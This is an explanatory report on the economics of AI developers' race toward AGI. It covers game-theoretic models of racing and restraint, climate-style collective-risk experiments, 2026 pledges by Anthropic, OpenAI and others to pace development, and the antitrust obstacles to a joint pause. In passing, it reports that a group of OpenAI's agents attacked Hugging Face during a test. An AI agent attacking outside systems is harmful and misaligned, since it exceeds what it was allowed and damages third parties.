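The two explanations predict different responses to competition. If developers are racing, a company with a long lead should test its models for longer than one with a rival close behind, and companies should cut testing short when a rival announces a release. If they think the risk is low, the size of the lead should make little difference. Comparing how long each company tested each model with how far ahead it was at the time would help distinguish the two explanations, although later models may take longer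 to test for other reasons.

Political behaviour is another test of why a developer takes risks. A developer that wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, should support binding limits on all of them, even while it works at full speed. One that thinks the gamble is worth taking should oppose them. But a company in the lead might support limits to keep competitors from catching up, and a worried company might oppose a law that it expected foreign rivals to ignore. A company's positions on specific rules are more informative than its general statements, especially whether it accepts rules that would remove its own advantage.

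New evidence of danger would also help distinguish between the explanations. A company going ahead because it thought the risk was low should slow down on its own if it became convinced the risk was high, whereas a company in Tan's race would carry on until it had some assurance about its rivals.

Each explanation may be true of some companies. A company that sees little danger would act much like the most reckless developer in Polborn's model, and its more worried rivals would match its standards to avoid losing. Convincing that company of the danger could then slow all of them down, while convincing its rivals that the danger is even greater would change little.

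## When a shared danger sustains restraint

In Tan's model, the size of a catastrophe has no effect on a developer that is sure its rival will deploy. But in several recent models, developers that can watch each other and respond hold back for purely selfish reasons, provided the danger is large compared with what they would earn by racing.

### A danger larger than the gain from racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, 2025) models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, one country is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A*, and the other gets *B*.

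Two countries that choose the same strategy have equal chances of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also imposes a loss *c* on both, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If neither country accelerates, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 before the cost of catastrophe, so its gain is 16. In general, the gain from accelerating alone is

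(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The table shows one country's expected payoff when *c* is below this gain and when it is above it.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

When *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. When *c* is 30, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, because accelerating against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 46. A loss from catastrophe of more than 16 is enough to make mutual caution an equilibrium, even though the first-mover advantage is 80, because accelerating improves a country's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

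However, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at any value of *c*. A country whose rival accelerates bears the cost whatever it does, so it gains 16 by accelerating too. The cost cancels out of its decision, as Tan describes, even though this model also allows restraint. This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing in later work. If the cost were 30 when one country accelerated and 50 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 14 by staying cautious and 10 by accelerating. Mutual caution would then be the only equilibrium.

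Countries can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma if they have time to respond to each other. In another version of the model, AGI could arrive in any of many rounds, and the countries choose again each round until it does. Suppose *c* is 10 and the countries agree to stay cautious unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Not counting income earned before AGI arrives, a country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival can respond, and 50 if it arrives later. A country that keeps the agreement gets 60. Breaking it therefore leaves a country better off only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in that round.

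Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant over time. If it rose as the technology improved, the threat of a response would weaken as AGI came closer, and an agreement that had held for years could fail late in development.

They also assume that both countries agree about the danger. If one thinks *c* is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried country, expecting this, will accelerate too. Adding options can also make matters worse. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

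### Racing ahead of a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, rather than choosing once. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises as they improve, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

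The danger depends only on how capable the leading company is. There is no danger while that company is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster has a hazard rate that may rise the further the company goes past it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, which are all the companies care about.

Until then, each unit of a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both companies race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both advance along the safety threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their profit growth. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, both prefer pacing when the hazard exceeds this gain.

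A leader that slows down alone can remove the danger for a while by staying on the threshold, because its rival has not yet reached it. But the rival keeps gaining on the leader, so the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth. Slowing briefly against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would have the same value. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

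| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The trailing company races until it catches up, while the leader slows or pauses if that is worthwhile. Both then advance along the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead. Slowing is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. By the same formulas, slowing would be worth 0.3699 if the rival also slowed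 after catching up.

The leader therefore risks a small loss for a larger gain. If its only options are to race immediately or to slow until its rival catches up, it should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join in. That threshold is far lower than the two thirds required in the simple coordination game at the start.

### How much danger would be enough?

The units in this example are arbitrary. If one unit of time is ten years, development at full speed raises a company's profit by about 20% a year, and the cutoffs are hazard rates of 5% and 10% a year. The example's discount rate of 3 becomes 30% a year, so these companies are rather impatient.

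A hazard of 5% a year is very high. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts imply a hazard below 0.1% a year for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the danger to profits were that small, the companies in the model would race.

The comparison isn't exact, because those experts were forecasting the future they expected, not an unrestrained race far beyond what safety research could handle. A smaller disaster could also end a company's profits permanently, for example if governments responded by closing the industry. And real executives care about their own lives and families as well as profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies counted any of the wider losses. Still, concern for future profits alone would probably not be enough to sustain restraint at the risk levels most forecasters give.

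Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4, because it shrinks racing's growth advantage over pacing. Patience also helps when the hazard rises during a race, because a patient company gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

Restraint can also come too late. Suppose two equally capable companies are already above the threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.9. If they pause, they remain exposed until safety research catches up. By the paper's formulas, waiting is better than racing only if catching up takes less than 0.12 units of time, or about 15 months if a unit is ten years. If it takes longer, both companies race, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

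### Hidden progress

A company can respond only to what it can see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it. Rivals learn about the model only when the company deploys it, so a company that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone notices.

Pacing fails below the lower cutoff even with a very short delay, can survive any delay above the upper cutoff, and may depend on the length of the delay in between. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units, or about six years if a unit is ten years. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09 units, or less than a year. A small amount of secrecy is therefore enough to undo pacing when the danger is only slightly above the level pacing requires.

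Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Each would give up some secrecy but gain a reason to trust the other's restraint.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers two companies that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when both have stopped. If the danger is high enough and each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither races forever, because a company that stops knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

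Competition can delay restraint even when both companies eventually stop. In one example, the companies compete for shares of a market while the hazard rises. With the parameters used for one of the paper's graphs, a company whose rival had never started would stop once the accumulated chance of disaster reached about 44%, while two active competitors can carry on until it reaches 78%. The parameters are invented, but the gap between the two figures illustrates how much danger competition can add.

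The outcome can be worse when news travels slowly. In another example, the hazard is so high that racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news of a rival's stop also takes one unit on average, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values per unit of current profit:

| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop together | 10 |
| It stops after learning that its rival has stopped | 6.9 |
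| It stops first | 4.7 |
| Neither stops | 1.2 |

Stopping first is much better than never stopping, but each company would rather its rival stopped first, so both may delay. If news took more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, stopping first would be worth less than racing, so racing until disaster would be an equilibrium.

Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both companies stopping immediately is one possible equilibrium. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, this equilibrium disappears, because the wait for proof is short enough that each company would rather see its rival stop first. If both wait, neither stops. If news is faster still, a company can accept the risk of stopping first, because a willing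 rival will soon follow.

### When does danger deter?

Tan says that Abraham and colleagues' model describes countries before a race begins, while his own describes rivals that are already racing. Restraint is still possible after a race has begun, as long as each side still has time to respond to the other. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, for example, the companies are already developing dangerous technology and may still hold back.

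In Tan's model, deployment ends the game, so the loser cannot punish the winner and the winner doesn't have to defend its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn profits continuously, so a company that races today can lose future income when its rival races in response. This is closer to the present industry, where companies release one model after another and study their competitors' releases. Tan's model would fit better if a developer came to believe that its next system would give it permanent dominance.

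The models also differ on whether one party's caution reduces the danger. In Tan's model and that of Abraham and colleagues, it doesn't if the rival goes ahead anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, a leader can lower the risk by slowing down, but a company that is behind cannot. If two companies are equally capable and only one slows down, the other keeps increasing the danger. Restraint by a single company is therefore most useful when that company has a clear lead, though it may lose that lead by slowing down.

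### Five conditions for cooperation

Whether developers cooperate depends on more than the size of the danger. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the coordination game at the start of the report shows how each works.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect one another to cooperate | The estimated chance that the rival will pace rises |
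| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The payoff when both pace rises from 4 to 5 |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little by cooperating alone | The payoff from pacing alone rises from 0 to 1 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by exploiting others' cooperation | The payoff from racing alone falls from 3 to 2 |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 |

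Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the confidence a developer needs that its rival will pace from two thirds to one half. If all four happened together, pacing would never leave the developer worse off than racing. Developers that cannot agree about the danger might therefore still be able to cooperate if they reduced the losses from restraint or the gains from cheating.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies and others could improve the conditions by correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and rewarding closer adherence to safety and ethical standards. Joint research could add to the shared upside, and oversight could build trust by letting developers check whether others are keeping their promises.

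### Groups that must reach a target

People in laboratory experiments don't always reach the better equilibrium. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six people €40 each and asked them to collect €120 between them over ten rounds. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, each person could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, its members kept whatever they hadn't contributed, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they faced a 10%, 50% or 90% risk of losing the rest of their money.

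A fair share is €20, or €2 per round. The table compares a successful group whose members all pay this share with a group whose members pay nothing and take the risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects to keep if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, it makes financial sense to let the group fail. At 90%, a group that reaches the target is five times better off than one that never tries. Yet only about half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and most groups across the experiment failed.

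*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high, but that most groups missed the target by a small margin. A narrow miss leaves a group worse off than a wide one. If all six members contribute €18, the group falls short at €108, and with a 90% risk of losing what they have left, each person can expect to keep only €2.20, compared with €4 if nobody had contributed.

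This is the same problem as in the coordination games. If a group has already contributed €100 towards its €120 target, a member should be willing to pay the last €20 to avoid a 90% risk of loss. But a member who thinks the others will contribute only €70 in total can't reach the target even by giving all €40, so paying anything is a waste. Success depends on what the members expect of one another as well as on how much they fear the loss.

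*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which groups did better, even when culturally mixed, if players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. Communication didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind. A few holdouts don't necessarily ruin the effort if the rest can make up the difference. This may not be possible with AI, since one developer's caution may do nothing to reduce the danger from another's system.

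### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Milinski's experiment, everyone knew that €120 would remove the risk. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens without this knowledge in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups that knew where a dangerous threshold lay usually avoided crossing it. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would cause made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where the threshold was.

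Their second study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied the amount of uncertainty and found a dividing line. Groups almost always crossed the threshold when the uncertainty was large, but often avoided crossing it when the uncertainty was small.

Changing one detail of Milinski's game shows why. The six players, their €40 each and the 90% risk stay the same, but the target is now equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180. If everyone contributes €20, the group has a 50% chance of reaching the target. One person who contributes €1 less lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. The saving adds 55 cents to what that person can expect to keep, while the added risk takes away only 15 cents, so every player has the same reason to give less.

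If all the players follow this reasoning, they can sustain contributions of at most about €12 each, which gives the group a 12% chance of success. The group would do best if everyone contributed about €24, which would give it a 69% chance. With a known target of €120, a person who held back €1 would turn certain success into failure. An uncertain target removes that sudden penalty, so each player can free ride at little personal risk.

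Cooperation can survive a small amount of uncertainty about the target. If the target were equally likely to be anywhere within €8 of €120, the players could sustain contributions large enough to cover the whole range. If the range widened to €9 on either side, each player would gain by giving slightly less. This sharp change matches the dividing line Barrett and Dannenberg found. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, a theoretical study by Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), also concludes that how risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is possible.

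Uncertainty about the damage is different because it doesn't change the threshold. Someone who doesn't know whether crossing the threshold will cost €30 or €50 can plan for €40, and one contribution can still decide whether the group crosses it.

Nobody knows what level of AI capability would be catastrophic, or how much safety work would prevent a catastrophe. One more month of testing probably reduces the danger slightly, while the company doing the testing bears all the losses from the delay. This resembles the game with the uncertain target. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's September paper know exactly where the safety threshold is, an advantage real companies lack.

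Uncertainty about where the danger begins doesn't always prevent restraint, though. The hazard in *Racing to Ruin* can represent a disaster that strikes when the technology passes an unknown point, and the two companies can still stop because each sees the other's decision and responds to it. Players in a ten-round experiment can also respond to one another, but not after the final round, so a player who free rides in that round has no reason to fear the others' response.

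Companies could also agree on a threshold, such as the capability thresholds OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. Everyone would then know when a company had crossed it. But crossing an agreed threshold doesn't itself cause a disaster, so it would replace a natural threshold only if the other companies responded or a regulator imposed a penalty.

### From €40 to an AI catastrophe

Students who lost €40 in these experiments could earn it back, so the loss wasn't ruin. People might be much more careful if failure meant death, so the share of groups that failed is weak evidence of how often AI developers would fail.

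The experiments also leave out much of the temptation to race. Players who contributed nothing kept their own money, but they didn't take anyone else's customers or gain power over the other players. An AI developer that cheats on an agreement might do both. Frontier developers may be better at coordinating, though, because they have more time than the students did and can hire experts, talk to one another and sign contracts.

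The comparisons between groups are more useful than the success rates. When Barrett and Dannenberg made players uncertain about the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even though the stakes were modest and nobody could win a race. A large prize for the winner seems unlikely to make that uncertainty less damaging. A test closer to AI development would give the leading player such a prize, hide some of each player's progress from the others, and end the game for everyone if disaster struck.

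## Promises to slow down, and the antitrust obstacle

Developers can try to win their rivals' trust by promising to slow down, and several publicly offered to do so in 2026. Their rivals had to decide whether to believe them and also had to consider American competition law, because an agreement between competitors to produce less is usually illegal.

### What makes a promise believable

A developer can promise to slow down whatever others do. A rival that believes the promise will slow down too if the two are in a coordination game, but will still race if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival also has little reason to believe the promise, because the developer that made it would do better by breaking it.

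A conditional commitment, which binds only if others do the same or a stated condition is met, avoids this problem. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report can each sign a promise to pace that takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 4. If either refuses, both race and get 2. Neither developer can lose by signing, as long as both keep the promise. But a developer that signed and then raced in secret would get 5, a gain of 1. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to outweigh that gain.

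A promise can also depend on a measured capability. A developer might promise to stop training once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, and to resume only when its safeguards are good enough. This is easy to promise because it requires no sacrifice until a model gets that far. By then the developer has a valuable product, and a motive to test the model leniently or raise the threshold.

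All these promises are more believable if rivals can see whether the developer is keeping them, if someone else judges the result, and if the developer would lose a lot by breaking them. Outsiders notice when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one, so a promise about training needs an inspector.

### Pledges with an exit

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

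In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, slowing down lowers the danger only if the company doing it is ahead, which gives this reasoning some support. The revised policy still allows the kind of pause that would help most. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, so a rival cannot count on the pause.

Other developers' policies also depend partly on what rivals do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Clauses like these protect a careful company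 from losing ground to less careful rivals, but they also mean that one careless release could lower several companies' standards, much as the most reckless developer does in Polborn's model.

### Offers to stop together

In mid-2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's offer in the essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

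Anthropic stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and the conditions were demanding. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody had built such a system, so Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the offer. Still, if the offer was sincere, rivals could infer from it that Anthropic would rather slow down than race if it could be sure they would do the same, as in the coordination game.

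In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, made an earlier appeal without such conditions, asking all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

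In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people had signed it by the end of the month, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and, according to Fortune (2026), wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, so there was no commitment to check.

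### Outside evaluators and a voluntary accord

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

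Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. An unconditional promise makes more sense here than it would for a pause, because letting evaluators in doesn't give rivals a lead. Their access could also supply the information that conditional promises depend on. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks.

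The limits on progress depended on rivals and on the government. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says the limits might cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer continued developing it.

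The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI also matched the promise on evaluators. But agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to a date or a threshold, and the promise on evaluators has proved hard to keep in full. The blogger thezvi writes that companies let evaluators in but do not give them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

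Evaluators may also be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions their independence and puts Anthropic's contract with one of them, the consultancy Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. Much of this problem would go away if a regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the whole industry.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord extends some outside checking to companies that had not already volunteered for it, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. If an auditor found that a company was ignoring it, the company would face only embarrassment. Political pressure may be weak too, since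 Trump has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

### Common thresholds and a six-week delay

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

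A shared number would help with a problem seen in the threshold experiments, where cooperation collapsed because players did not know where the danger began. But perplexity depends on the text used in the test and on how a model divides it into pieces, so every company would have to take the same test, preferably one run by an outsider. Extra training or better tools can also make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well. Altman endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, so there is not yet a specific limit that a company could violate.

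In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If they are that close, Anthropic will seldom have the significant lead that its February policy requires for a pause.

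This delay did not depend on rivals, but outsiders could not easily confirm it. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, so the delay set back its next model by less than six weeks of work. Evaluators with full access could check the training schedule and publish what they found.

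Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants Congress to impose much stricter ones on every frontier developer:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
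- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block those whose risks were unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

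In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to impose a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted on its own. This is consistent with a developer that wants to slow down only if its rivals do too, but also with a leading developer that wants to hold its competitors back.

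A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A cap like this would need an agreed way to compare machine and human intelligence, and someone to apply it to unreleased models.

The slowdowns that took place in 2026 were mostly unilateral. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and Anthropic later postponed its pretraining. Neither company waited for its rivals to stop, which counts against the view that competition rules out all restraint. But a company can probably accept a delay of several weeks and remain among the leaders, while a delay of a year would be a much harder test of its restraint.

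### How a joint slowdown can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output, which usually let companies charge more. A joint pause could be illegal per se because competitors would be agreeing to develop and release fewer products.

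A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was dangerous.

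Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and separate lawsuits by the states.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If the companies promise one another to stop, a court might treat the arrangement as illegal per se. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but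 one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

The features that make a promise to slow down believable can also make it illegal. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties help reassure rivals, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models hold back without signing anything, which suggests a way to avoid some of the antitrust difficulty. American courts generally do not infer an agreement merely because competitors independently match each other's behaviour. If evaluators published their findings, developers could respond to one another in this way, and a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its rivals. But independent responses are sometimes hard to distinguish from an agreement reached in public.

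### The September lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement began with the July statement and was mostly made on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders endorsed it. They also say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

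They object to companies deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court used much the same reasoning against the engineers.

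The plaintiffs' case is weakest where they have to show that the companies committed themselves to slowing down, because public approval of a proposal with no dates or limits may not be enough. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission. Altman's reply that they could begin without an exemption helps the plaintiffs more, but he was referring to work on giving the public confidence in AI safety, which need not include a joint slowdown. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage companies from making their promises more specific.

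### What officials could change

Most current and former antitrust officials who have commented think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

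Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. He said his division was also considering new guidance, although Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

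The 2014 statement is a good model for telling rivals about a dangerous flaw in a model or a new method of attack. It is less helpful for a joint slowdown, because it covers technical data, whereas a slowdown involves release dates, investment and the pace of research. These are competitive decisions that the agencies expect companies to make separately. Officials who say that cooperation on safety is already legal are mostly not addressing whether companies could legally agree to a pause.

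Several legal tools could reduce the uncertainty.

| Tool | What it would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described | Subscribers and state governments could still sue |
| Agency guidance | Companies learn how federal enforcers would judge a type of cooperation | Courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it |
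| Statutory safe harbour | Congress limits or removes liability for certain cooperation, and can include private lawsuits | Anything outside the wording of the law stays risky |
| Legal duty to stop | Companies obey a law, so they need no agreement with one another | Congress has to pass the law, and someone has to set the thresholds |

A business review letter would have been little protection against the September lawsuit, because private subscribers brought it. Existing safe harbours are also too narrow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit the damages they pay, but it exists to help companies do research together rather than agree to do less. A July 2026 bill backed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect developers when they share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation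 Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*), but it would not cover a pause.

A legal duty to slow down would solve the antitrust problem most completely. The federal government has already delayed frontier models under its existing powers. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Because the companies were obeying the government, they did not need to agree with each other.

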